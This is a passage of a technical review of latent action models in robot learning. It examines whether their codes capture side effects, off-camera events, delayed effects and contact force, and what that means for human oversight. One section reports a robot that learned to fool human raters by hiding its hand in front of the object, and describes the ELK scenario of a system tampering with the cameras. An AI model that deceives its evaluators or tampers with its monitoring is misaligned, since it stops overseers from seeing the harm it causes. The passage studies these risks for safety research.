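| AC-LAM | The whole frame, from codes that add up | Recorded if the change is large enough |
| Object slots | The slots that best predict commands | Lost unless it shares a slot with the arm |
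| MaskLAM | The agent's pixels | Mostly lost |
| Agent-State LAM | A short description that distinguishes nearby frames | Mostly lost once the water settles |
| MVP-LAM | Another camera's view as well | Recorded if both cameras see enough of it |

None of these methods tests what the agent caused. They select changes by size, position, persistence or usefulness for predicting a command, and a side effect like the water can resemble a distractor like the passer-by in all of these respects. Each method therefore probably keeps both or removes both. Losing the water may not matter much for training a robot, but it matters a great deal for oversight, since a filtered code could be nearly the same whether a push spilled nothing or flooded the worktop.

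Researchers could test this fairly simply by having a robot repeat the same recorded push with full and empty cups, in front of still and moving backgrounds. They could then probe each model's codes for the wet patch and the background, with and without the model's filter. If the filter lowered the probe's score for the water as much as for the background, it would be discarding side effects along with distractors.

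## Causes and effects outside the frame: the television example

A code can record water spreading across a worktop in full view, but other causes and effects happen off camera. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a video of a television whose channel changes from time to time. The video looks the same whether the set is faulty and changes channels by itself or somebody off camera is using a remote control.

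Suppose the channel changes on 30% of the steps from one frame to the next. A faulty set that nobody is watching could do this, and so could a perfect set whose owner presses the remote on 30% of steps. So could a slightly faulty set whose owner presses on about 22% of all steps, if it changes by itself on 10% of the steps when nobody presses. More hours of the same video would make the 30% estimate more precise but wouldn't help us choose between these explanations.

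A latent action model could reduce its training error on this video by recording each channel change in the code, because the earlier frame doesn't show when the channel is about to change. The code and the error are the same under all three explanations. If the set is faulty, someone who reads the code as an action would be wrong every time, because nobody did anything.

### What a second viewer adds

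Schur proposes using videos of several people, each labeled with who was watching. If one viewer's television changes on 10% of steps and another's on 60%, something about the viewers must explain the difference. If they can affect the television only through their actions, they must be using the remote differently. But the second viewer may own a worse television, and if the fault doesn't show in the picture, we can't rule this out from the video.

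For a current picture o, a viewer e and a possible action a, the model is:

P(next picture | o, e) = sum over a of P(next picture | o, a) × P(a | o, e)

Viewers have different habits, but an action has the same effect whoever takes it. With enough video of each viewer, we can measure the left side of the equation. Schur's theorem gives conditions under which the left side determines both factors on the right.

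The rates of 10% and 60% don't determine them. Let u be the chance of a channel change when somebody presses the remote, and v the chance when nobody does. Each viewer's rate is an average of u and v, weighted by how often that viewer presses. If pressing makes a change more likely, both rates must lie between v and u, so v is at most 10% and u is at least 60%. Many combinations remain:

| Chance of a change without a press (v) | Chance of a change with a press (u) | First viewer presses | Second viewer presses |
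|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% of steps | 60% of steps |
| 5% | 80% | 7% of steps | 73% of steps |
| 10% | 60% | never | always |

Schur's method selects the explanation in which the actions differ least in their effects. It does this by minimising det(TᵀT), where each column of the matrix T lists the probabilities of the possible next pictures after one action. For the television, this quantity equals (u − v)², so the method selects the bottom row, which is wrong if the remote works every time and the set never changes by itself.

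The theorem guarantees the right answer only when the viewers' habits are "sufficiently scattered". With two actions, this means that for every picture on the screen, one viewer must always press the remote and another must never press it, and hardly anyone watches television that way. With three actions, no viewer has to make the same choice every time. Six viewers would be enough if each took one action 70% of the time, another 30% of the time and the third never, with no two viewers splitting their choices the same way. But for each action, there must still be some viewers who never take it when a given picture is showing.

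When the condition holds, the method recovers what each action does and how often each viewer takes it. It needs a few labelled examples to identify which action is which, and the number of possible actions must be known in advance. Schur outlines how to train neural networks on this principle but reports no experiments, so nobody has shown how well it works when viewers differ only moderately.

### Ruling out the faulty television

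*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) proves a similar result without viewer labels. The theorem concerns a version of LAPO that uses discrete codes and penalizes randomness in choosing them. Under its assumptions, every action gets its own code, and that code means the same thing in every situation.

The theorem assumes that the current picture and the action completely determine the next picture, with nothing left to chance. This excludes a television that changes channels by itself. Someone who applied the theorem to such a television would count every spontaneous channel change as a press of the remote.

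| Assumption about | Schur | Lachapelle |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nobody caused | Allowed | Excluded |
| Labels showing who acted | Required | Not required |
| How people behave | They differ strongly in every situation | The situations in which they take different actions overlap |
| Number of actions | Known exactly | No more than the number of codes |
| Actions that look the same | Merge into one | Excluded |

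The overlap requirement deals with predictable actions, which the code also omitted in the linear model. If people pressed the remote during every advertisement and at no other time, the code could be the same for pressing and not pressing. Lachapelle also requires the situations in which people take a given action to form one connected range. Otherwise, the same code could mean "left" in one group of scenes and "right" in another.

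Footage of ordinary kitchens violates both sets of assumptions. Things boil over or fall when nobody is acting, and different people have different kitchens, so who is acting affects the setting as well as the choice of action.

### Closing a cupboard

A picture may not be enough to identify the physical change that produced it or the command that caused that change. Nam and colleagues compare the problem to squaring a number. Both 1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the original number can't be recovered from the square alone. Similarly, different combinations of commands and distractors can cause the same physical change, and different physical changes can produce the same picture.

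Suppose a person wearing a head camera closes a cupboard quietly. The next day they close it with the same visible movement, but their other elbow knocks over a glass behind them. If the two pairs of frames are identical, the inverse model computes the same code. In a system that adds random noise to its codes, the codes can differ, but the difference is unrelated to the glass. If a glass falls in one closing out of twenty, the best estimate from these frames is a 5% chance every time. A probe for the broken glass would have an R² of 0, however powerful it was.

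Under Schur's theorem, the two ways of closing the cupboard count as a single action, and its frequency is the sum of how often people do each. That is correct if the question is about pictures, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to know about the glass.

More video from the head camera would only add more examples of both events with the same frames, and a larger model or a longer code wouldn't help either. In practice, the two pairs of frames would rarely match exactly, because the elbow might jolt the camera slightly. The code could then include a faint clue, but a tight bottleneck would probably leave it out, and the wearer might jolt the camera for many other reasons.

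### Two older cases from alignment research

Well before latent action models, AI safety researchers knew that what a camera shows can differ from what happens. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that learned from people's judgements of which behaviour looked correct. In one task, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

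To a single camera, a hand around an object can look much like a hand in front of it, because the image loses most of the information about distance. The same ambiguity affects a latent action code. But the robot failed because its training favoured whatever people approved of, which pushed it towards the misleading position. Ordinary latent action training puts no such pressure on the person or robot in the video. That could change if developers trained a robot to produce codes that an overseer approves of, since the robot would then not be penalised for damage done out of view.

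Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described a more general version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then choosing actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras instead of producing a good result. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. The model may predict the same pictures whether the diamond stays in the vault, somebody tampers with the cameras, or somebody leaves a fake in its place.

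In that thought experiment, the model contains information about the tampering, and the open problem is how to extract it. The cupboard example poses a more basic problem. A latent action model that received identical frames has no information about the glass, so better methods of reading its code can't recover any. Extra cameras could supply that information in the case of a careless elbow, but they would be less reliable against an AI system that could tamper with all of them.

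### Another camera

The best evidence that extra cameras help is about depth, not accidents behind the camera. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* trained a latent action model on synchronised video from two fixed cameras. The inverse model compared patches across both views before computing a single code. A probe for the robot's commands reached an R² of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for a one-camera version. Much of the gain came from movement towards or away from the original camera, where the score rose from 0.62 to 0.83. On recordings from a real robot, the second view raised the score for one direction of movement from 0.45 to 0.88.

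More video from single cameras did not close this gap. The researchers also started a one-camera model from LAPA's network, already trained on 970,000 robot recordings, roughly a hundred times as much data. The extra training mainly improved the directions that one camera already showed well. Robot success rates followed the same order: 48.9% with one camera, 52.7% with one camera and LAPA's earlier training, and 56.2% with two cameras. Policies that used no video reached 42.7%. The difference between the two best figures is small, so these results are stronger evidence about depth in the codes than about robot performance.

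*MVP-LAM* also gained more from extra viewpoints than from extra data or a larger network. However, its inverse model receives frames from only one camera at a time, so a code from the head camera couldn't record the glass even if another camera had filmed it. An inverse model that receives both views could record it, but the overseer would have to keep the second camera running after training, which wasn't necessary for the robots in the two-camera experiments.

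Giving the inverse model a view of the glass is necessary but not sufficient. The forward model must also have to predict what that second camera shows, because otherwise recording the glass doesn't reduce the training error. And under the linear model, rare events take up little room in a code. Suppose that a falling glass changes the second camera's picture by 4 units, and that the hand's movement has a variance of 1. If the glass fell in half of all closings, its variance would be:

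4² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4

A one-number code would then record the glass. If it fell in one closing out of a hundred, its variance would be:

4² × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.16

The code would now record the hand, although each accident is as large as before. An overseer who cares about rare accidents therefore needs a longer code and a second camera, or a separate accident detector.

Other sensors could also help. A microphone would pick up the crash whichever way the cameras faced, and a power meter would show when somebody switched on a kettle. As with the second camera, the forward model would have to predict the new signal. None of the latent action models described so far learns its codes from sound or electricity use.

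### A kettle that steams later

Sometimes the camera records an effect, but long after the action. Suppose a person switches on a kettle and leaves the room, and the kettle steams three minutes later. In the two-camera experiments, each code covered a quarter of a second, so about 720 codes would separate the switch from the steam. The code for the switch describes a moving finger and perhaps a small light. The code for the steam describes a white cloud in an empty kitchen. Neither code records that the switch caused the steam, and the steam appears to happen by itself, as the channel change did.

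One could compare frames further apart. Two frames three minutes apart would include the steam, but the code would miss the action if the finger appeared in neither frame. The code would also have to describe everything else that changed in the kitchen in that time. Somewhat longer gaps should help with a cup that takes a second to topple, and LAOM already compares frames up to ten steps apart. No published test seems to measure how the gap affects a code's record of delayed side effects.

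An alternative is to give the networks several frames at once, which Lachapelle's theorem allows because the current and later observations can each be a series of frames. But at 20 frames a second, three minutes of video is 3,600 frames, which the model would still have to compress into a code.

Schur's theorem doesn't apply to the kettle if the observation is a single frame. The theorem assumes that the next frame depends only on the current frame and action. But a kettle that is nearly boiling can look exactly like a cold one, so whether steam appears next depends on an earlier action that the current frame doesn't show.

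Memory can connect events that are far apart in time. *LTM* (2026) converts each pair of consecutive frames into a code and gives the robot's policy an ordered list of past codes, along with the current image and the instruction. If the list reached back far enough, it would cover both the switch and the steam, and a network could learn that the steam usually follows the switch. But the list still couldn't include anything that the individual codes didn't record. In the cupboard example, it would be the same whether or not the glass fell, unless the person later looked round or swept up the pieces on camera.

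### Tests with hidden changes

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether latent action codes record effects that are behind an obstacle or outside the frame. *Segment to Focus* comes closest, with a test that placed a random rectangle over part of the agent in the Distracting Control Suite. With MaskLAM's mask, the probe's error hardly changed as the rectangle grew. Without the mask, the error more than doubled, because the rectangle hid more of the body's movement while the background video kept playing. This is encouraging for robots that work in cluttered places. But the rectangle hid part of the actor, and the legs that remain visible reveal much about how the rest of a running body is moving, whereas a glass behind the camera has no visible part from which to infer its movement.

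Researchers have studied hidden changes more thoroughly in video world models. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) had video generators start a process, such as pouring water or deflating an air mattress, and then hide it for a while by putting an obstacle in front of it, switching off the light or turning the camera away. Their benchmark has 225 such tasks. When the process stayed in full view, it progressed in an average of 84.6% of videos from Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. When it was hidden, it progressed in only 17.4% of Veo 3's videos and 13.1% of Sora 2 Pro's. The air mattress, for example, stopped deflating when the light went out.

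Models that let the user steer the camera did even worse, with progress in at most 3.4% of videos. Adding memory did not solve the problem. In one system built around a memory module, the process froze while the camera was turned away, and the scene was almost unchanged when the camera turned back. The generators could evidently depict these processes, since they usually did so when the process stayed in view. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is partly responsible, because much of the video with complicated camera movement shows static scenes. They tested models available in early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

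These generators are not latent action models, but the result matters to anyone who checks a code by using a forward model to generate its consequences. Even if the code correctly records that somebody switched on the kettle, the forward model might not simulate the water heating while the kettle is out of frame.

*LiveWorld* (2026) attributes the freezing to a design that treats changes in the world and changes in the camera's view as one process. It keeps a separate description of the world, updates it even when nobody is looking, and produces the camera's view from it. *World Observer* (2026) instead uses a panoramic video to track what the main view misses. It also notes that a generator can drift towards hidden events that are plausible but wrong, and that memory is limited to evidence the system has already observed. A recorded panorama could therefore show an overseer the broken glass,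 while a generated one could show only the model's guess about it.

*World Observer* also criticises benchmarks such as Ma and colleagues' for relying on a vision-language model to judge whether an object's reappearance looks natural, because the model can't verify where the object went. This objection is weaker against the finding that processes freeze, because it is fairly easy to see that a mattress has stopped deflating. Ma and colleagues also found that their automatic judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

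*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) has the tasks closest to the cupboard and kettle examples, although its models receive the real actions instead of latent codes. In one simulated task, a robot arm pushes an object that may be behind an obstacle, so the resulting image can look the same whether the arm hits or misses. In another, early steps such as turning on a stove or filling a kettle determine whether later steps are possible, often with no immediate visible sign.

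Zhou and Zhang measured how well each model's predicted futures separated actions with different outcomes. The score is the chance that two futures with different outcomes are further apart in the model's internal representation than two with the same outcome, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pushing task, a model trained mainly to reconstruct images scored 0.61, the best existing model scored 0.71, and Zhou and Zhang's model scored 0.84. Their training method uses the simulator's record of hidden outcomes to push apart futures that look alike but end differently. The robot's success rate was 74.6% with their model, compared with 65.1% with the best existing model. In the kitchen task, the share of planning failures caused by overoptimistic predictions fell from 18.4% to 9.7%.

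The competing models didn't receive the outcome labels, so the labels themselves may account for part of the gain. Outside a simulator, the labels would have to come from object trackers, touch sensors or human observers.

This repair would be harder to apply to latent action codes. In Zhou and Zhang's models, filling the kettle and leaving it empty are different inputs because the model receives the robot's commands. A latent action model receives only the frames, so training on outcome labels can't teach it to separate actions that look identical. Such labels could still help when the actions differ by a faint visible sign, such as the light on a kettle's switch, which ordinary training might leave out of the code because it changes so few pixels.

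## Force and contact: peeling a cucumber

An effect can be hidden even when everything is in frame. A camera can show the hand, the peeler and the cucumber throughout without showing how hard the blade presses. The blade slides over the skin if it presses too lightly and digs into the flesh if it presses too hard.

### Pressing without moving

A firm surface hardly moves when a hand presses on it, because it pushes back equally hard. The depth of the dent is:

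dent = force ÷ stiffness

Suppose a surface has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre. A gentle press of 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a large apple, dents it by 0.02 mm. A press of 20 newtons dents it by 0.2 mm. If each pixel covers 1 mm, both dents are smaller than a pixel.

The two pictures might still differ very slightly. A shift of a fifth of a pixel changes the brightness along an edge a little, and a fingertip flattens as it presses harder. But a short code is unlikely to record these differences, because omitting larger movements adds far more error. A hand that travels 50 mm moves 250 times as far as the deeper dent. Using distance moved as a rough measure of change in the picture, omitting the hand adds 62,500 times as much squared error as omitting the dent, even before counting the extra pixels the hand covers.

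Force is easier to see when something accelerates, bends or slips. A net force of 2 N moves a half-kilogram cup 2 cm in a tenth of a second, while 20 N moves it 20 cm. A sponge with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m compresses by 2 mm under 2 N and by 20 mm under 20 N. But the picture alone is often not enough to infer the force. Sliding a full cup at a steady speed takes twice the force of sliding one half as heavy, although the movement looks the same.

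If a held object doesn't slip, we can infer a minimum grip force but not a maximum, which we need to judge the risk of damage. Suppose two fingers hold a cup that weighs 5 N, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Each finger must squeeze with at least 5 N to keep the cup from slipping, but 6 N and 60 N look the same until the cup cracks. Slips can also be hard to see. *HiTac-WAM* (2026) notes that the start of a slip may leave only a weak or delayed trace in camera images, so a score based on appearance can count a failed grasp as a success.

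### How well video predicts force

Some force can still be inferred from sight. For *FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)*, Dessalene, He and colleagues (2026) recorded about 27 hours of kitchen work by people wearing camera glasses and gloves with force sensors on the fingertips and palm. They trained video networks to predict the measured forces from the images alone.

The main test of this training was how much it helped with recognising actions. With the trained network frozen, accuracy at naming verbs on a kitchen benchmark rose from 41.7% to 46.5% for one network and from 59.2% to 62.0% for another. The gains on this benchmark almost vanished when the whole network was trained on it. Some of the improvement may come from the additional first-person footage rather than the force measurements.

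Dessalene and colleagues also used the gloves to label when a hand was touching something, and trained a network to detect contact from a single image. The network was right 95.6% of the time on their own recordings, and 87.3% and 82.2% on two other datasets. This is good evidence that contact is often visible. But detecting contact is easier than estimating how hard the hand presses, and the team left out frames in which the force was too weak to count clearly as contact or no contact.

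The best evidence on the size of the error in newtons comes from *EgoPhys* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *EgoPhys* used head-camera video to predict the peak force with which people pulled and pushed things like drawers and doors, and checked the predictions against measurements from an instrumented hand-held gripper. On 36 test clips, the average error was 5.2 N, or about 30% of the true force, and the median was 3.5 N. Simpler networks had average errors of 8.8 to 9.3 N.

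Much of this estimate seems to come from recognising the situation. For example, a network can learn that a certain kind of drawer usually takes a certain force to open. A version that used only general features of the scene and objects had an average error of 5.8 N, compared with 7.0 N for one that used only changes between frames. Dong and colleagues randomly split 336 clips from only 18 scenes, so the network had probably trained on many of the scenes it was tested on. They leave unseen scenes and objects to future work.

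This is awkward for latent action codes, because a good code describes the change between frames and leaves out the scene. Someone reading the code could also look at the frame, but they would then be relying on what such a scene usually requires.

Simulated training data can hide the same problem. *EgoPHI* (Ilic, Schuchert and colleagues, 2026) estimates forces across the hand and the object from a single image and the object's known shape. Its average error was about 2 N lower than that of earlier methods, and the team also tested it on a real cube and cylinder fitted with sensors. But a simulator calculated the training forces from how close the hand and object surfaces were. Two presses with the same recorded pose therefore have the same force label, even if one person pressed ten times as hard.

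### Predicting the robot's own joints

A force that doesn't show at all is an extreme case of a more common problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *villa-X*, point out that closing a gripper or rotating a robot's hand may change few pixels but matter a great deal for control. They therefore add a second forward model, which predicts the robot's future joint positions and commands from its current joint positions and the code:

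loss = error in predicted picture + error in predicted joint positions and commands

The full loss also has a codebook term. Like EgoLAM's wrist labels, the second error penalises a code that omits a small turn of the gripper. The second forward model also receives a label for the dataset and its control rate, so the code needn't record which robot is moving.

The change helped unevenly. A small network predicted robot commands more accurately from the new codes than from codes trained on pictures alone. In simulation, policies using the new codes succeeded 40.8% of the time on one robot, up from 32.3%. On another robot, the rate rose only from 57.4% to 58.5%, and success at drawer tasks fell from 42.6% to 38.4%.

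However, this can't make the code record something that the two frames don't show. Joint positions also reveal little about how hard the arm presses on a firm surface, since the arm is in almost the same place at 2 N as at 20 N. Human video has no joint readings, so Chen and colleagues drop the second error there.

### A code built from commands and touch

In *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026) get information about force from touch sensors. Their two-armed robot had four sensors on its fingertips, each measuring how a soft surface deforms at 700 points. For each of four tasks (peeling a cucumber, flipping a fried egg, cutting celery and wiping a plate), they guided the arms by hand through 150 demonstrations, recording commands, touch readings and camera images 30 times a second.

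Their method, ILA, compresses a stretch of commands and touch readings into a code:

z = encoder(commands, touch, images up to the start)

predicted commands, predicted touch = decoder(z)

Training reduces the errors in both predictions, so the code has to represent the contact as well as the movement. A code for 128 time steps, a little over four seconds, contains 32 tokens of 128 numbers each. A policy learns to generate these codes from current visual and touch data and the robot's own position, and the decoder turns the codes into commands.

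Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on codes from peeling demonstrations to find out what the codes contained, then tested the probes on ten new demonstrations. As a stand-in for force, they added up the sideways deformation of each fingertip sensor, in the sensor's own units rather than newtons.

| Code learned from | Error in predicted force stand-in | Error in predicted commands |
|---|---|---|
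| Commands and images | 3.548 | 0.0676 |
| Commands, images and touch | 0.195 | 0.0837 |

Adding touch reduced the force error by about 95% and increased the command error by about 24%. The second code had received the touch readings, so its low force error shows that it retained them, not that force could be inferred from other inputs. The first row is more informative about video. Force was hard to read from that code even though its encoder received the true commands, which an ordinary latent action model never does.

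The robot's performance suggests that information about contact is useful. Each cell below gives two success rates, first for a policy that received touch readings but generated commands directly, then with ILA.

| Type of policy | Peeling | Egg flipping | Cutting | Wiping | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 50% → 75% | 85% → 95% | 16% → 50% | 65% → 100% | 26.0 points |
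| Pretrained on images, language and robot actions | 15% → 50% | 25% → 85% | 6% → 37% | 75% → 95% | 36.5 points |
| Also predicts future video | 70% → 70% | 20% → 80% | 41% → 45% | 80% → 100% | 21.0 points |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, with every cut scored separately in the celery task. The gains don't come from touch alone, because the ILA policies also received extra visual features. A narrower test with the pretrained policy removed touch from the action code but still gave the policy the touch readings. Success fell from 50% to 20% on peeling and from 37% to 10% on cutting. Touch as an input was evidently a poor substitute for including contact in the action code.

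An exact record of the commands isn't enough either. Zheng and colleagues put the objects back where they had been in a successful demonstration and replayed its commands. The robot flipped the egg every time, but peeling succeeded only 40% of the time and wiping 50%. For peeling, they had to use a new cucumber of similar shape and size, and a small difference in its surface can change how deeply the blade cuts. Peeling was also hard because the robot had to remove, pick up and put down three complete strips in a row.

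ILA requires recorded commands and touch sensors, so it cannot be used on ordinary web video. It shows what information codes learned from video alone lack, but it does not repair those codes.

### When the touch sensor is a camera

Many touch sensors are small cameras. A GelSight sensor, for example, films the back of a soft gel pad as objects press into it. Two experiments with world models suggest that training on this footage like any other video, with the usual training error, would still miss much of what matters.

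Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTS*, recorded 4.9 hours of people handling three objects with hand-held GelSight sensors. Their world model receives the sensors' movements and predicts both the ordinary camera views and the touch images. They express force as extra movement, adding 0.5 mm in the pressing direction for each newton by which the force increases:

movement given to the model = measured movement + 0.5 mm/N × change in force

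In one test clip, a sensor travelled 21.7 mm towards a block and touched it near the end. The force term added just 1.2 mm, but only the model that received it predicted the gel's imprint. The model that received movement alone predicted a blank gel. Its input showed how far the sensor had moved, but not exactly where the block's surface was.

The model with force has an advantage in this comparison because Ma, Xu and colleagues calculate the force from the same touch recordings that the model has to predict, so its input already contains some information about the answer. That weakens the result as a test of prediction, but it still shows that the movement and the earlier images were not enough to determine when contact occurred.

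The blank prediction scored slightly better on pixel error. Suppose an imprint darkens 100 pixels by 10 units each. A blank prediction has a total squared error of 10,000. A prediction that puts the same imprint elsewhere, with no overlap, has an error of 20,000, because it is wrong both where the imprint is and where it was predicted to be. A model can therefore score better by leaving out the contact than by predicting it in the wrong place.

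The difference is also hard to see in averages over all the test clips, because contact begins or ends in few of them and an imprint covers only a small part of the gel. Including force changed the average scores by at most 0.3 decibels for the ordinary camera views and 0.6 for the touch images, and not always for the better. In another clip, where the sensor lifted off, the model without force showed the imprint for two frames too long and scored 6.8 decibels worse than the model with force.

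Wu, You and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile-WAM*, compared 5,000 pairs of neighbouring touch images and found no clear linear relationship between how much the pixels changed and how much the contact changed. A slip might alter few pixels, and an obvious change in the image might involve little physical change. They estimated the change in contact from deformation visible in the same images rather than measuring force independently. Still, the comparison shows that adding up pixel differences can discard information about contact that the images contain.

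Wu and colleagues' remedy is to make the model predict both the touch images and six numbers that summarise how the two gel pads deform. On nine simulated tasks, simply adding touch to a video-based policy changed the success rate from 15.6% to 15.1%. Preventing the touch data from disturbing the video predictions raised it to 28.4%. Adding the six numbers, together with a mechanism that directs the policy's attention to touch when contact changes, raised it to 32.7%. Because the six numbers and the attention mechanism were added together, we can't tell how much the six numbers contributed.

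A latent action model trained on touch images would probably need a similar target. Otherwise its code could record the most visible changes in the gel and omit a slip.

### Checking for excessive force

Suppose an overseer wants an alarm to sound whenever a robot presses a plate with more than 20 N. If the code comes from ordinary video, presses that look identical get the same code. Say the robot makes 100 identical-looking wipes, pressing with 5 N in 99 of them and 40 N in the other. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is 5.35 N for every wipe, so an alarm based on it never sounds.

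A probe could look accurate in testing and still fail in this way. If force varies mostly between tasks, a probe can score well by recognising the task and predicting its usual force, but it could then miss force that is excessive for that task. Testing for this failure would require varying the force while keeping the task and visible movement the same, then checking the probe on scenes it had not trained on.

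Codes can still help when force visibly changes an object. A code may record a crushed box or a bent handle if the bottleneck has enough capacity. By then it is too late to prevent the damage, and a filter that keeps only the robot's pixels may remove the visible evidence.

ILA's codes allow an earlier warning, because the decoder can turn a code into predicted touch before the robot moves. On held-out demonstrations, the average error in the force stand-in was 1.9 to 2.0 units, against 2.4 to 2.9 for policies that predicted touch alongside their commands. The actual contact may still differ from the prediction if the cucumber is firmer than expected. The stand-in also measures only sideways deformation, so an overseer concerned about a crushing grip would need the decoder's full prediction, which includes how far each sensor is pressed inwards.

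Measuring the force directly is more reliable. Ma, Xu and colleagues estimated the force on their touch sensors with an average error of 6.4%, compared with about 30% for the video estimates of drawers and doors. But they tested the sensors on a calibration machine, where conditions were much easier, and could not measure the error during real handling. Each sensor also needs its own calibration, because its gel and lighting affect the result.

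A robot without touch sensors may still record evidence of how hard it pressed in its commands. Some robot arms press on a surface by aiming for a point slightly beneath it. If the arm gives way by 0.5 mm per newton, the value that Ma, Xu and colleagues assume, it aims 1 mm below the surface to press with 2 N and 10 mm below to press with 20 N. The two presses may look the same in the pictures, but the gap between the commanded and actual positions differs. An overseer can use that gap only if the robot logs both positions, because a code computed from the pictures does not contain it.

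## Putting the goal into the code with language

A written instruction often states what somebody was trying to do, which pictures and force readings don't. Many robot recordings come with one, such as "put the cup in the sink". In *Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these instructions in their system, UniVLA, to train codes that leave out movement unrelated to the task. *MVP-LAM* later modified UniVLA. Other teams have since described their codes in terms of tasks or even intentions. Each team uses these words in a narrow sense, which doesn't imply that someone could read the intended effect from the code.

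### Two stages of training

UniVLA compares the DINOv2 features of frames about one second apart. In the first stage, both networks also receive the instruction, ℓ, which a language network has turned into numbers:

z₁ = inverse(o, o′, ℓ)

ô′ = forward(o, z₁, ℓ)

The forward model can use the instruction to predict part of what happens, so repeating that information in z₁ would waste the code's limited capacity. Training should therefore fill z₁ with changes that the model can't predict from the instruction, such as a person walking past, a shaking camera or a new object coming into view. Bu, Yang and colleagues call these codes task-irrelevant.

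The second stage removes the instruction, freezes the first codebook and adds a second code with a codebook of its own:

(z₁, z₂) = inverse(o, o′)

ô′ = forward(o, z₁, z₂)

Since z₁ already covers the passer-by and the camera, z₂ reduces the error most by supplying the information the instruction used to provide. The policy learns to predict only z₂, the task-centred code.

The method uses the fact that, in the linear model, predictable actions drop out of the code. Suppose an instruction tells a worker to push a cup left or right while the curtain sways. The hand's movement has a variance of 9, and the instruction predicts 8 of it. The curtain's movement has a variance of 4. In the first stage, the instruction leaves only 1 unit of the hand's variance to explain, so a one-number z₁ records the curtain. In the second stage, a one-number z₂ records the hand. Without instructions, the same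 two steps would put the hand in z₁ and the curtain in z₂.

But the instruction doesn't predict everything the hand does. If z₁ had room for two numbers, it could record the curtain and the unpredicted part of the hand's movement, including any slip. The slip would then count as task-irrelevant, and an overseer who read only z₂ could miss it.

Bu, Yang and colleagues also say that task-centred codes should leave out things other than the actor's own movement, such as steam rising from a kettle during "boiling water". But the person boiling the water wants it to get hot, and the steam shows that it has. A code that met this design goal would record the hand on the switch and omit the evidence of the intended effect. Whether training achieves this probably depends on the wording of the instruction. "Boil water" helps to predict steam, so the steam could end up in z₂, while "press the switch"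 is less useful for predicting it. Most of UniVLA's instructions describe short actions rather than larger goals.

### Task-centred and task-irrelevant codes compared

Bu, Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of code by training a policy on each, using only first-person human video, and then fine-tuning both policies on LIBERO's simulated tasks. A third policy used codes made with Genie's method, without instructions.

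| Group of tasks | Task-centred codes | Task-irrelevant codes | Genie's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.2% | 68.0% | 89.8% |
| Object | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.8% |
| Goal | 90.2% | 67.2% | 77.2% |
| Long | 79.4% | 0.2% | 69.6% |
| Average | 88.7% | 56.5% | 82.3% |

The gain over Genie's method was largest on the Goal tasks, at 13 points, and only 1.4 points on the Spatial and Object tasks. The Goal tasks keep the objects and their layout the same and change only what the robot has to do, so the result fits the idea that z₂ records what the instruction determines.

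The task-irrelevant codes failed almost completely on the long tasks but reached 90.4% on the Object tasks. Either these codes still contain a good deal of information about the action, or most of that score came from fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations per task. The comparison doesn't include a policy without pretraining, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

Success rates also don't show what the codes contain. On LARYBench, Nie and colleagues found that a classifier using UniVLA's codes named 18.6% to 19.1% of actions correctly in each of three tests. With LAPA's codes, which involve no instructions, it named 14.6% to 23.6% correctly. For predicting the path of a robot's hand, UniVLA's average error was 0.87, slightly better than LAPA's 0.97 but far worse than the 0.25 from V-JEPA 2's ordinary video features. Since the codes usually can't be used to identify an action, such as picking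 something up or putting it down, they are unlikely to show the purpose of that action.

The method also needs instructions that vary between clips. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, rebuilt UniVLA's two stages and trained them on one simulated task at a time, with video playing behind the robot arm. The codes were no better than plain LAPO's. If every clip has the same instruction, it explains none of the differences between clips, so it can't help the model put the arm's motion in one code and the background video in the other. This was a harsh test for UniVLA, which normally trains on many tasks at once.

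### "Task" as the arm and the named object

In their own method, Nikulin and colleagues put language into the prediction target. They give a vision-language model each frame with a written prompt, then average the model's internal features into a single list of numbers. The forward model has to predict this list for the later frame. The list differs from frame to frame even when the prompt stays the same, so training gets a separate signal at every step.

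They first tested the principle with a perfect target. They rendered each simulated scene with and without the film, and trained the networks to predict the clean version from the cluttered one. The resulting codes were as good as those trained entirely on clean video. Using the vision-language features as the target worked nearly as well and didn't require a clean copy. Over ten tasks, with at most 16 labelled runs for each, these features raised the success rate with distractors up to sixfold.

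Of the eight prompts, the one that worked best told the model to ignore the background and focus on the arm and the object named in the task. It outperformed a prompt that stated the robot's task and asked for the next logical action. The resulting code is "task-centric" in the sense that it describes visible changes in the parts of the image relevant to the task, much as a mask would, so it probably loses spilled water too. The experiments measured how well a probe could recover commands and how often the robot succeeded, but they did not test whether a code distinguishes two purposes behind the same movement.

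Other systems use language in similar ways. *LatBot* (2025) uses a vision-language model to highlight the actions, interactions and transitions that change a scene. *ConLA* (Dai, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels such as "picking" and "placing" to draw codes for the same kind of action together, and reports a 12.5-point gain over LAPA on a simulated benchmark. But a verb doesn't specify the purpose of an action, because "pushing" is the right label whether or not somebody meant to move the cup.

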